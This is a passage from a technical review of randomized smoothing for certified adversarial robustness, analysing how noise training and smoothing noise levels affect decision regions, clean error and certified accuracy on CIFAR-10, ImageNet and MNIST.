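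Slowly changing scores also vary less across noisy copies of an input. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) shows that the base classifier's Lipschitz constant affects this variance. With less variance, the same number of copies gives a tighter confidence bound, and so a larger radius.

Using the runner-up's share of the vote can also enlarge the radius, but it requires confidence bounds on all the classes at once. The standard correction divides the permitted failure probability equally among the classes, which makes each bound much looser when there are 1,000 of them. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* reduces this loss by merging the rarely chosen classes into one group, which typically leaves three to five groups to bound on ImageNet.

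Training with noise lowers the local Lipschitz constant, the limit on how fast the scores change near a given input. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the same paper estimates this constant at 235 without training noise, 19 with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 3.8 with $\sigma = 1$. The perturbed risk does not measure this smoothness directly. One experiment used a network designed for a low constant, trained at $\sigma = 0.5$ and smoothed at $\sigma = 0.12$. Radii based on estimates of the local constant were closer to the robustness seen under attack than the standard certificate was. The attack probably overstated the network's robustness somewhat, because it did not target the smoothed classifier directly.

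Those radii are approximate because the estimated Lipschitz constants come from a search for the steepest change, which the search can miss. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a provable upper bound, but for the 110-layer network trained at $\sigma = 0.5$ it is about $10^{10}$. With a constant that large, the ramp is practically a jump and the certificate is the ordinary one. Even the estimated constant of 3.8 for the network trained at $\sigma = 1$ would reduce the slope by only about 0.3% if that network were smoothed at the same noise level.

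## Can training on noise make the smoothed classifier worse?

It can, because noise affects both what the base classifier $f$ learns and the vote over its predictions. Minimising the perturbed 0–1 risk gives the best classifier for single noisy inputs, but a different classifier may produce a better vote.

Minimizing the perturbed 0–1 risk can make the smoothed classifier $g$ less accurate, even on the three points at $-1$, 0 and 1 with labels $+$, $-$, $+$. At $\sigma = 1$, the classifier with the lowest perturbed risk returns $+$ everywhere, so $g$ mislabels the middle point. If $f$ instead returns $-$ between $-0.9$ and $0.9$ and $+$ elsewhere, its perturbed risk rises from 33% to 41%. But the correct label gets 63% of the votes at the middle point and 57% at each outer point, so $g$ labels all three correctly.

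For any finite set of points with two labels and any $\sigma$, there is a base classifier whose smoothed version labels every point correctly. Gaussians centred on different points are linearly independent, so a suitable $f$ can put the vote share slightly above or below one half at each point separately. The majorities may be tiny, which would make the certified radii tiny too. The noise threshold that Gao and colleagues prove therefore limits what noise training can fit, but not what a smoothed classifier can fit on a finite set.

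### Smoothing shrinks curved regions

Smoothing does not move a flat boundary between two labels, because a Gaussian centred on one side has more than half its mass on that side, however large $\sigma$ is. This is why Cohen and colleagues find that a two-class linear classifier and its smoothed version are identical.

Smoothing moves curved boundaries. If there are two labels, A and B, and the region labelled A is convex but not a half-space (a ball, for example), then at any point on its boundary the region lies entirely on one side of a plane through that point, but doesn't fill that side. Less than half the probability mass of a Gaussian centred at that point is therefore in the region, so $g$ returns B there and the boundary of A moves inwards.

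Mohapatra and colleagues work out how fast a ball shrinks. Its centre is the last point to lose label A, and this happens when more than half of the noise vectors are longer than the ball's radius. Noise vectors get longer as the dimension grows, so the noise level at which the ball disappears falls quickly:

| Dimension | $\sigma$ at which a ball of radius 1 disappears | Smallest radius that survives $\sigma = 0.5$ |
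|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 3.5 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.018 | 27.7 |

In high dimensions, the noise vector has almost constant length and is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. A ball of radius $R$ therefore shrinks to a radius of about $\sqrt{R^2-d\sigma^2}$. For $d = 3{,}072$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a radius of 100 becomes 96, 50 becomes 42, and 30 becomes 11.

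The certified radius at the centre also falls short of the true distance to the edge of $f$'s region. For a ball of radius 1, that distance is 1, and the certified radius approaches 1 as $\sigma$ goes to zero if the vote share is known exactly. In practice, sampling with 100,000 draws limits the certified radius to about $3.8\sigma$, so a very small $\sigma$ gives a small radius, while a larger one shrinks the smoothed classifier's region. The best $\sigma$ gives a certified radius of about 0.81 in three dimensions and 0.39 in fifty.

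With $c$ classes, a label can win with less than half the votes, but it always needs at least a share $1/c$. Mohapatra and colleagues use this condition to prove that a class region inside a ball of radius $R$ vanishes once

$$\sigma > R\sqrt{c/d}.$$

The bound is conservative. For ten classes in CIFAR-10's dimension and $\sigma = 0.5$, it covers regions that fit in a ball of radius 8.8, but the exact calculation raises the radius to about 27.

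They also apply the two-class version to images. Pixel values between 0 and 1 put every image within $\sqrt{d}/2$ of mid-grey, so if a class region stays inside that ball, no input in the region can be certified once $\sigma$ exceeds 0.71. For CIFAR-10, the exact threshold is about 0.5. But a real network's regions need not stay inside the ball. A network labels every point in the space, so at least one class must have an unbounded region. Noise training also gives the network many examples with pixel values far outside the normal range, which extends the regions further.

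Unbounded regions can also shrink. Suppose label A covers the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive. At the corner, A gets only a quarter of the votes. Along the diagonal, the boundary of $g$ lies $0.77\sigma$ inside the corner. Far along either edge, the boundary barely moves because it is practically flat there.

Mohapatra and colleagues prove that, with two classes, smoothing moves the tip of any cone-shaped decision region narrower than a half-space inward, by a distance proportional to $\sigma$. For a cone whose sides are at 45° to its axis, in CIFAR-10's dimension and at $\sigma = 0.5$, their bound guarantees that the tip moves by at least 9.8, and the actual distance is about 28. With ten classes, their proof requires the angle between side and axis to be below 83° for CIFAR-10.

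For irregularly shaped regions, these theorems describe the smallest ball or a bounding cone around the region. Pal and Sulam point out that a region can shrink in this sense without the new region lying inside the old one.

### One class takes over

So far, $f$ has been fixed, but noise training changes it before the vote. Mohapatra and colleagues give an example in which this change causes most of one class to be classified as another. Half of the data belong to a class centred on 0. The other class has a large cluster on one side of 0 and a small, distant cluster on the other. The example starts with Gaussian clusters, then reduces their widths to zero to get three points.

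For a concrete case, put 50% of the data at 0 with label A, 40% at $-1$ with label B, and the last 10% at $+9$, also with label B. ERM can place its boundaries halfway between neighbouring points, at $-0.5$ and $4.5$. The best classifier on noisy inputs has its left boundary at about

$$-0.5 - 0.22\,\sigma^2.$$

The boundary moves left because A outnumbers its near neighbour five to four. When the noise is strong enough to make 0 and $-1$ hard to tell apart, A is the better guess on both sides. At $\sigma = 2$, with the same noise in training and in the vote, the two base classifiers compare as follows:

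| | Boundaries halfway | Lowest perturbed 0–1 risk |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries of $f$ | −0.5 and 4.5 | −1.39 and 5.12 |
| Perturbed 0–1 risk | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Error of $g$ on clean inputs | 0 | 40% |
| Certified accuracy at $r = 0.4$ | 100% | 60% |
| Certified accuracy at $r = 1$ | 10% | 60% |

Minimizing the noisy objective lowers the perturbed risk by one percentage point but raises the clean error of $g$ from zero to 40%. All the errors are at $-1$, so $g$ classifies every A correctly but only a fifth of the Bs.

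The comparison reverses in the last row. The points at $-1$ and 0 have different labels and are only 1 apart, so no classifier can be correct on both with radii above 0.5. The noise-trained classifier misclassifies the point at $-1$ but has a radius of 1.36 at 0. Whether training on noise has made $g$ worse therefore depends on which radius the user needs.

Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the region of the central class, A, grows in proportion to $\sigma^2$ whenever B's small cluster is far enough away. If B's clusters hold shares $\tfrac12-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ of all data, at $-a$ and $ka$, the condition is $k > 1/(2\epsilon)-1$. It puts the mean of B on the opposite side of A from B's main cluster. Heavy noise reduces the problem to comparing class means, so everything on the main cluster's side eventually resembles A more than B. In the example, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $k = 9$, which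 is above the required 4, so the mean of B is at $+1$.

Their second theorem, for the three-point version, gives a noise level above which the vote mislabels the whole main cluster. The theorem requires $k > e^2/\epsilon-1$, or about 73 for $\epsilon = 0.1$, so the example shows that the effect can occur well outside the range their proof covers. They give the resulting accuracy gap between the classes as $1-\epsilon$, but it should be $1-2\epsilon$, or 80 percentage points here, because the main cluster makes up a fraction $1-2\epsilon$ of its class.

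### Regions that shrink twice

Pal and Sulam look for general conditions under which noise training helps or hurts. They consider two labels, 0 and 1, and write $h(x)$ for the probability of label 1 at $x$. Let $\alpha$ be the level of the training noise and $\beta$ the level of the smoothing noise. Their measure is the excess clean risk:

$$\Delta(\alpha,\beta) = \text{clean error of } g \;-\; \text{clean error of the Bayes classifier}.$$

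At $\alpha = 0$, training uses clean inputs. Noise training helps at a given $\beta$ if some $\alpha > 0$ gives a lower $\Delta$ than $\alpha = 0$ does. $\beta$ is held fixed because the user chooses it to reach a required certified radius.

The inputs that the clean Bayes classifier labels 1 may form several separate regions. Pal and Sulam call the spacing between these regions the interference distance. One version is the smallest distance between any two regions, and another is the largest. The idea is that noise makes widely spaced regions shrink independently, while close ones affect each other.

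The first theorem gives a family of problems in which training on noise makes the smoothed classifier worse. The regions with label 1 are balls, $h$ is $0.5+\tau$ inside them and 0 outside, and both kinds of noise are uniform over a ball. If the balls are farther apart than the radius of either noise distribution, then $\Delta(0,\beta) < \Delta(\alpha,\beta)$ for every $\alpha$ in that range.

In the proof, training noise averages $h$ over each point's surroundings, which shrinks every ball that $f$ labels 1. The vote then shrinks the balls again. If every label is certain and the noise is Gaussian with $\sigma = 0.5$ in 3,072 dimensions, the vote alone reduces a ball's radius from 50 to 42. When training noise has already reduced the radius to 42, the vote reduces it to 31. Nothing outside the balls offsets this shrinkage, because no noisy copy moves far enough to reach a neighbouring ball.

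When labels inside the balls are uncertain, training on noise moves even flat boundaries inwards. If label 1 has probability 0.6 inside a region and 0 outside, a noisy input gets label 1 only when at least 83% of the noise distribution around it falls inside, which moves a flat boundary inwards by about $0.97\sigma$ for Gaussian noise. When labels are certain, training on noise does harm only if the boundary is curved. The balls must also be large enough for their label to win $g$'s vote, since otherwise $g$ misclassifies them with or without noise training.

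Mohapatra and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that noise training expands compact classes. Their reason is that a compact class has more of its points near the boundary than a spread-out one, and they argue that this expansion partly offsets the shrinkage from the vote. The two accounts assume different densities. Suppose label A covers the interval from $-1$ to 1, label B covers a long stretch on either side, and the training noise has $\sigma = 0.5$. If both have the same density, the boundaries of $f$ barely move from $\pm1$. If A is three times as dense as B, they move out to $\pm1.34$, and if it is a third as dense, they move in to $\pm0.66$. Pal and Sulam's theorem describes evenly spread data. In the mixture example, the central class expands because it is denser than its main neighbour.

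### A general upper bound

Pal and Sulam extend the shrinking argument to regions of any shape. Within each region $k$, they take a ball of radius $\omega_k$ in which $h$ differs from one half by at least $\tau$. They show that $g$ still agrees with the clean Bayes classifier on a smaller concentric ball $B_k$, so

$$\Delta(\alpha,\beta) \le 1 - \sum_k P(X \in B_k), \qquad \text{radius of } B_k = \omega_k - r_\alpha - r_\beta.$$

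The loss $r_\beta$ is the median length of the smoothing noise. A point that lies deeper than this inside a region of $f$ keeps the majority of its votes. The loss $r_\alpha$ is the length that the training noise stays below with probability $0.5/(0.5+\tau)$, which is also the median if the labels are certain. A ball whose radius would become negative contributes nothing. (For regions with label 0, the printed formula has $0.5/(0.5-\tau)$, which exceeds 1 and so cannot be a probability. By symmetry, the formula for label 1 applies there too.)

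Pal and Sulam conclude that no benefit from noise training can be expected without stronger assumptions about the data. Their family of separated balls supports this conclusion by showing that noise training can make the smoothed classifier worse. The bound also rises with both noise levels, but that alone does not support the conclusion, because an upper bound can rise while the quantity it bounds falls.

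For images, the bound is vacuous. At $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, $r_\alpha$ and $r_\beta$ are each at least 27.7, so a region must contain a ball of radius more than 55 to contribute anything. The largest ball that fits inside the space of valid images has a radius of 0.5, so the bound only limits the excess risk to 100%.

### Regions close enough to merge

Noise training can help when regions with the same label are close together. Pal and Sulam give a one-dimensional example with uniform noise, shown here with rounder numbers. Two intervals of length 1 have label 1, and the gap of 0.2 between them has label 0. The data are spread evenly over all three pieces, from $-1.1$ to $1.1$, and $h$ is 0 everywhere outside this range. The training noise is uniform with width 0.5, and the smoothing noise is uniform with width 4.1.

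1. Without noise training, $f$ gives label 1 to the two intervals, which have a total length of 2. The smoothing window has length 4.1, so label 1 never gets more than $2/4.1 = 49\%$ of the votes. The smoothed classifier returns 0 everywhere and errs on 91% of the data.
2. With noise training, a window of width 0.5 around any point in the gap contains the whole gap and 0.3 of the neighbouring intervals. Label 1 has 60% of the window, so $f$ fills the gap.
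3. The region with label 1 now has length 2.2, or 54% of the smoothing window at the centre. The vote flips to label 1 on all the data, and $g$ errs only in the gap, which is 9% of the data.

If the gap widens to 0.6, the training window at its centre contains only label 0, so $f$ no longer fills the gap with label 1. Label 1 still has a total length of 2, so the vote returns 0 everywhere, and $g$ misclassifies 77% of the data with or without noise training.

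Training noise of width 0.5 fills only gaps up to 0.25. Noise training also does not help if the gap is below 0.05, because filling it adds too little length to win the vote, and $g$ still returns 0 everywhere. Whether noise training helps therefore depends on the interference distance, the lengths of the regions, and the width of the smoothing noise.

Pal and Sulam proved a general theorem that such families exist for some choice of data, training noise and smoothing noise. They also ran a two-dimensional simulation, placing discs of radius 10 at random in a square of side 100 and varying the minimum spacing. With a spacing of 3, no level of training noise helped at any smoothing level they tried. With smaller spacings, some levels of training noise helped once the smoothing noise was strong enough.

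They take the example as evidence that the two noise levels need not be equal. Matching them here would be useless in their model, because training noise of width 4.1 would give label 1 a probability of at most 49% at every point, so $f$ itself would return 0 everywhere.

### Labels where there are no data

The one-dimensional result depends heavily on the label $f$ assigns beyond the two intervals. There are no clean data there, so either label gives the same empirical risk, and Pal and Sulam set it to 0. If $f$ continued label 1 outwards from each interval, the vote would return 1 everywhere, even without training on noise.

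Their formula for noise training, the plain convolution, has a related problem, because it counts the empty space as label 0. Under the true, density-weighted posterior, every noisy input just beyond an outer end came from an example with label 1, so the best $f$ returns 1 up to 0.25 past the end. This changes the result for the wider gap:

| Error of $g$ on clean inputs | Gap 0.2 | Gap 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
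| No noise training, label 0 outside the data | 91% | 77% |
| Noise training, plain convolution | 9% | 77% |
| Noise training, true posterior | 9% | 50% |
| No noise training, label 1 outside the data | 9% | 23% |

The third row still assumes label 0 beyond the reach of the noisy data. With the true posterior, noise training helps at both gaps, so widening the gap to 0.6 does not remove the benefit. With label 1 continued outwards, noise training does not help at either gap. The true posterior also reverses the conclusion about matching the noise levels, because when both widths are 4.1, the classifier predicts label 1 everywhere and the error at the narrower gap is 9%.

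The theorem about separated balls is more reliable. If the data are spread evenly and the balls are far from the edge of the data, the plain convolution and the true posterior agree at the points that matter for the theorem. The mixture example uses the true posterior throughout and confirms that training on noise can make the smoothed classifier worse.

### Clean risk and certified accuracy

Pal and Sulam study only the clean risk of $g$. They note that this is a lower bound on its risk under attack, so a smoothed classifier with a high clean risk cannot be robustly accurate. A low clean risk, however, does not guarantee a low risk under attack. In the one-dimensional example, a shift of $\delta$ changes at most a fraction $\delta/4.1$ of the votes. This certifies a radius of 0.15 at the centre, where label 1 has 54% of the votes, and a radius of zero at the outer ends, where the vote is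 tied. Noise training therefore lowers the clean error by 82 percentage points but yields almost no certified robustness, even though the smoothing noise is 4.1 wide.

### Imperfect learning

The theorems also assume that training finds the best possible classifier. Pal and Sulam relax this assumption for the family of separated balls by letting the learned score differ from the ideal one by up to $\eta$ at every point, with $\eta$ below one half. The distance between the balls must now be more than twice the radius of either noise distribution. By their theorem, training noise then raises both the highest and the lowest excess risk that such a score can have.

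The proof supports this for the highest excess risk, but supports it for the lowest only when $\eta$ is small enough that the balls cannot grow. With a larger $\eta$, the learning errors can exactly cancel the shrinkage, so the lowest excess risk in the proof is zero at every level of training noise.

They also offer a bound for any learned classifier. The bound is $\Delta(\alpha,\beta)$ plus the probability that the learned and ideal base classifiers differ on a clean input. It does not hold in general, because the vote depends on noisy inputs. In the one-dimensional example without noise training, the version of $f$ that outputs 0 outside the data and the version that outputs 1 there agree on every clean input, but their smoothed versions disagree on all of them. Measuring disagreement on noisy inputs instead wouldn't be enough, because a close vote can flip when very few noisy copies change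 label.

Pal and Sulam found that some training noise always helped on two image datasets, and they suggest that real classes consist of closely packed regions. But they did not measure the interference distance of either dataset, and they say it remains unclear how to do so efficiently. Imperfect learning is a simpler explanation for the improvement. In their analysis, a classifier trained without noise has learned $h$ everywhere, including at points that only noisy inputs reach, but a real network trained on clean photographs often mislabels such inputs. Noise training can correct these errors however the classes are spaced, so its success on images is weak evidence about the interference distance.

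## What do experiments show about noise level and noise sampling?

On photographs, a network trained only on clean images is nearly useless as a base classifier. In 2021, Mohapatra and colleagues took the clean-trained networks released by Cohen and colleagues, smoothed them at several noise levels and measured the accuracy on each class. Without smoothing, accuracy on the ten CIFAR-10 classes ranged from 78% to 96%. At $\sigma = 0.12$, it ranged from 0% to 100%. At $\sigma = 0.25$, at least eight classes were at 0% and the best was at 72%. At $\sigma = 0.5$, at least eight were at 0% and the best was at 98%.

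Because the classes are equally common, the overall accuracy at $\sigma = 0.5$ was between 10% and 20%, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was 98% on one class and 0% on eight others, which suggests that the network gives most noisy images the same label. On ImageNet, the median class accuracy fell from 78% without smoothing to 10% at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 0% at $\sigma = 0.5$.

This collapse probably happens mostly because the network wasn't trained on noisy images. Mohapatra and colleagues connect it with the shrinking of decision regions, but their noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks still got 55% accuracy on the worst class at $\sigma = 0.25$, so smoothing alone doesn't force accuracy to zero.

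Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2020 on four datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). Smoothed networks lost their accuracy at much lower noise levels when trained only on clean images. At noise levels high enough for smoothing to offer useful protection against attacks, these networks were already inaccurate on unattacked images.

### Accuracy and radius as the noise grows

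The standard reference figures for noise-trained networks are those that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, with equal training and smoothing noise. They used a 110-layer residual network on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a 50-layer one on 500 ImageNet images. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, and the column for $r = 0$ is the ordinary accuracy of the smoothed classifier:

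| Dataset | $\sigma$ | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 77 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 66 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 47 | 34 | 22 | 14 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 |

All the zeros come from the sampling limit of about $3.8\sigma$ on any certified radius. On ImageNet, $\sigma = 1$ also certifies 19% of images at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3, which no smaller $\sigma$ in the table can do. (The paper's summary table credits the 19% to $\sigma = 0.5$, but the sampling limit there is 1.9.)

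On CIFAR-10, the best noise level for a given radius is roughly equal to that radius, but it is often only slightly better than the next best. At $r = 0.25$, for example, certified accuracy is 61% with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 60% with $\sigma = 0.12$. The ImageNet figures are less precise because they come from 500 images, which gives each percentage a standard error of about two points. On ImageNet at $r = 0.5$, certified accuracy is only three points higher with $\sigma = 0.25$ than with $\sigma = 0.5$.

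Certified accuracy falls more slowly with radius on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. At $\sigma = 1$, three quarters of the correctly classified ImageNet images have a certified radius of at least 1, compared with fewer than half on CIFAR-10. This fits the argument that larger images stay recognisable under more noise.

Mohapatra and colleagues extended the CIFAR-10 measurements to $\sigma = 3$, again with equal training and smoothing noise. They report the ACR, the mean radius of correctly classified images alone, and the accuracy of the worst and best classes. Dividing the ACR by the mean radius of correct images gives the overall accuracy:

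| $\sigma$ | ACR | Mean radius, correct images | Implied accuracy | Worst class | Best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 82% | 68% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 75% | 55% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 64% | 42% | 82% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 47% | 21% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 35% | 10% | 61% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.40 | 27% | 5% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 18% | 1% | 41% |

The implied accuracies agree closely with those Cohen and colleagues measured. The radius of correct images grows with $\sigma$ only because the formula multiplies by $\sigma$. In units of $\sigma$, the radius falls from 2.8 at the lowest noise level, which requires $q$ to be 99.7%, to 0.6 at the highest, which requires only 73%. So heavier noise makes the votes much closer even on the images that $g$ gets right.

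### Some classes lose much more than others

Cats are the worst class at both $\sigma = 0.12$ and $\sigma = 1$. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that smoothing becomes more biased as $\sigma$ grows, and raise this as a fairness problem. Their figures support this up to $\sigma = 1$, where the gap between the best and worst classes reaches 52 percentage points. The gap narrows to 40 points at $\sigma = 3$ because the best class gets worse too. But the ratio of best-class to worst-class accuracy keeps rising, from 1.4 at $\sigma = 0.12$ to 3.5 at $\sigma = 1$ and more than 30 at $\sigma = 3$, where accuracy on the worst class is far below the 10% that guessing would give.

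Part of the gap is unrelated to noise, since the clean-trained network already had a gap of 18 points without smoothing. The rest could come from shrinking regions, from a base classifier that favours some labels when an image is hard to read, or from classes whose distinguishing details are too fine to remain visible under the noise. Overall class accuracies can't separate these causes. Counting which labels the misclassified cats receive, both for single noisy copies and for the vote, would help.

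### One noisy copy per image, or fifty

The usual training step draws one noise vector per image. Mohapatra and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with 10, 25 and 50 draws per image, averaging the loss over the draws. Each cell gives the accuracy of the worst and best classes in per cent:

| Draws per image | $\sigma = 0.12$ | $\sigma = 0.25$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
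| 1 | 67–94 | 55–90 | 46–84 | 22–73 |
| 10 | 76–96 | 68–92 | 51–84 | 28–74 |
| 25 | 78–96 | 65–93 | 52–81 | 27–72 |
| 50 | 68–97 | 48–84 | 0–87 | 3–64 |

Ten draws improve the worst class by 5 to 13 points at every noise level, and 25 draws do about as well. With 50 draws, the gap between classes is wider than with one draw. It grows by only a point or two at the lower noise levels, but at $\sigma = 0.5$ it grows from 38 points to 87, and one class is never recognised.

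A single noise draw already gives an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, and more draws only reduce the variance. At each noise level, all four rows therefore have the same objective, so the differences between them must come from the training runs. Mohapatra and colleagues had expected extra draws to remove a bias in the estimate, so they take the result at 50 draws as a sign of a more fundamental problem with noise training.

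Performance on the worst class improves at 10 draws, holds at 25 and then collapses. A failed training run is a more likely explanation than a flaw in the objective. For instance, the learning rate may not have suited the steadier gradients, or each batch may have held many copies of fewer images. If steadier gradients were bringing the network closer to a true minimum that neglects some classes, the worst class should get steadily worse as the number of draws rises.

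The collapse is too large to be ordinary variation between runs, since the one-draw results in the table of radii vary by only 1 to 5 points up to $\sigma = 1$. The most useful extra measurement would be the noisy cross-entropy on the training set. If it was higher after training with 50 draws than with 25, the optimiser failed to minimise the objective. If it was lower, the objective itself or poor generalisation would be a more plausible cause.

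### Training noise that differs from the smoothing noise

Cohen and colleagues held the smoothing noise at 0.5 and varied the training noise. Certified accuracy was lower whenever the two levels differed, and too little training noise seemed to reduce it more than too much did.

In 2023, Pal and Sulam trained networks at much more closely spaced noise levels between 0 and 1 and smoothed each one at levels in the same range. For MNIST, they used a small convolutional network and 100 noisy copies of each of the 10,000 test images. For CIFAR-10, they used a larger network and 200 noisy copies of each of 4,000 test images. Some amount of training noise always reduced the error of $g$, but the best amount did not always equal the smoothing noise.

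The two findings are compatible, because Pal and Sulam measured the error of $g$ on clean inputs and Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy. To classify an image correctly, $g$ needs only a majority, so a network trained at a different noise level can make fewer errors by reaching a narrow correct majority on more images. A certificate at radius $\sigma$ needs $q$ to be at least 84%. Matching the noise levels is the natural way to get $q$ that high, because training then minimises the loss on the same distribution of noisy inputs used in the vote. Matching raises the average of $q$, but that doesn't guarantee the best certified accuracy at any particular radius.

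The grid also can't determine the best training noise very precisely. With 4,000 images, an error rate near 30% has a standard error of 0.7 points. Comparing networks on the same images reduces the uncertainty, but neighbouring training noise levels may still be indistinguishable when their error rates are close.

Later tests mostly keep the trained network fixed and vary the smoothing noise. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) did this on CIFAR-10 with 110-layer networks trained at noise levels of 0.25 or 0.5. ACR was highest when the smoothing noise was at or near the training noise. The networks were trained on inputs with both noise and adversarial perturbations, so the result may not carry over exactly to training with noise alone. Hase (2024), in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, fixed the training noise at 0.5 and varied the smoothing noise. This again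 showed a trade-off between accuracy and certified radius.

Such tests help someone who already has a trained network choose the smoothing noise. A user who needs a certain radius instead starts with a fixed smoothing noise and has to choose the training noise. The best pairing can differ between the two cases, because a network trained at 0.5 might do best when smoothed at 0.5, while a network trained at 0.6 might do even better when smoothed at 0.5.

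### Training accuracy and test accuracy

A high loss on noisy test images can mean that the network failed to fit the noisy training images, or that it fitted them and failed to generalise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, report both accuracies for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. During training, they drew the noise level for each image at random between zero and an upper limit, and the table lists results by noise level:

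| $\sigma$ | Noisy training images | Noisy test images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% | 5.2 |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% | 9.6 |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% | 22.4 |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% | 37.2 |

At $\sigma = 0.25$, the perturbed 0–1 risk is 0.6% on the training images and 38% on the test images. The network has ample capacity and the optimiser works, so the problem here is generalisation. A low perturbed risk on the training set is therefore very weak evidence about the votes on new images.

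The errors are also spread across many images. Ford and colleagues measured the error rate under noise separately for each CIFAR-10 test image, using a network trained and tested at $\sigma = 0.1$. About 40% of the images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. The other 60% had $q$ above 0.999, which is enough for a certified radius of 0.31.

On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, fitting is harder and the gap between training and test accuracy is smaller. As the noise level rose from 0.1 to 0.8, accuracy fell from 89% to 65% on noisy training images and from 74% to 54% on noisy test images, so the gap narrowed from 15 points to 11. Accuracy on clean test images was 75.9% for a network trained without noise and still 72.4% for the one trained at 0.8, probably because the random noise levels included many low ones.

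Gao and colleagues found that the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed as noise increased on all four of their datasets, including CIFAR-10. This need not conflict with the result of Ford and colleagues, because Gao and colleagues measured the smoothed classifier rather than single noisy copies and used a different CIFAR-10 network and training schedule. Gao and colleagues use the gap as a proxy for estimation error, and see its narrowing as support for their theorem that noise leaves fewer labellings to choose from. A narrower gap is not in itself a benefit, since on ImageNet both accuracies fall and the gap narrows only because training accuracy falls faster.

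Their experiment with random labels tests the theorem more directly. They gave every MNIST image a random label from 0 to 9, so that a network could fit the training set only by memorising it, and repeated this 30 times. Without noise, a small convolutional network reached 100% training accuracy every time. With noise, training accuracy fell steadily as $\sigma$ rose, and smoothing the network lowered it further. Test accuracy stayed near 10%, which is chance level for ten random labels.

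Gao and colleagues regard this as empirical verification of the theorem. The results do show that noise training makes arbitrary labels harder to memorise. But the theorem concerns the kernel vote, and a real network can fail well below the vote's threshold because it is too small or its training ends too early. In these runs the learning rate fell by 5% after each pass, so it was down to 1% of its initial value after 90 of the 200 passes. A larger network with a longer schedule might have memorised more. The wide network on CIFAR-10 fitted 99.4% of its noisy training images, though with true labels, which are easier to fit.

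### Other kinds of corruption

Training on Gaussian noise can make a network worse at handling other changes to an image. Ford and colleagues tested this with a standard benchmark of corruptions such as blur, fog and reduced contrast. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network averaged 76% accuracy, one trained with noise up to 0.1 averaged 81%, and one trained with noise up to 0.4 averaged 75%. Under the most severe loss of contrast, the ordinary network got 86% and the two noise-trained ones got 19% and 18%.

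A network trained on Gaussian noise can lose accuracy if the noisy images are altered afterwards. On the heaviest Gaussian noise in the ImageNet version of the benchmark, a noise-trained network was 57% accurate. When the same noisy images were JPEG-compressed, its accuracy was 10%, although people can hardly see the difference. Perturbed risk is an average over one exact noise distribution. Randomized smoothing can rely on that average because it adds the noise itself, immediately before running the network.

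### Is the base classifier itself robust?

Noise training gives the base classifier $f$ some resistance to attack, even without a vote. Gao and colleagues attacked noise-trained networks with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss while staying within a set distance of the image. At low noise levels, these networks withstood attack about as well as their smoothed versions did, and on some datasets the two accuracy curves almost overlapped. However, the smoothed classifiers faced a different attack designed for them, and a failed attack does not rule out that other perturbations would succeed.

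Ford and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain the connection. As in the derivation of the certificate, the boundary is flat, so the nearest error is at distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$, which is 0.23 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and $q = 0.99$. At that $\sigma$, a noisy CIFAR-10 image is typically 5.5 from the original, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. A network can therefore classify an image correctly under nearly all random perturbations of length 5.5 and still fail on a chosen one of length 0.23.

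They then compared this formula with real networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabeled 1% of noisy copies, and used gradient attacks to look for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the linear prediction. Noise training increased both the tolerated noise level and the distance to the nearest error. Adversarial training, which trains on attacked images, had a larger effect on the distance and a smaller one on the tolerated noise.

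The certificate covers only $g$. For a flat boundary between two labels, $f$ and $g$ are identical, which may be why Gao and colleagues found so little difference at low noise. For other boundaries, $f$ can misclassify a point much closer to the input than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(q)$.

Suppose $f$ labels every point correctly except those in a ball of radius 1, whose edge comes within 0.1 of a CIFAR-10 image. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the ball contains less than $10^{-3000}$ of the noise distribution. All 100,000 noisy copies will get the right label, and the smoothed classifier $g$ will receive a certified radius of 1.9. That certificate doesn't cover $f$. If $f$ is run once without added noise to save computation, a perturbation of length just over 0.1 can change its prediction.

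The nearest error can also be much farther away than the formula predicts. For example, if $f$ is wrong only outside a ball of radius 5.7 around the image, $q$ is again about 0.99 at $\sigma = 0.1$. So the error rate under noise does not determine how near or far the nearest error is from the clean image.

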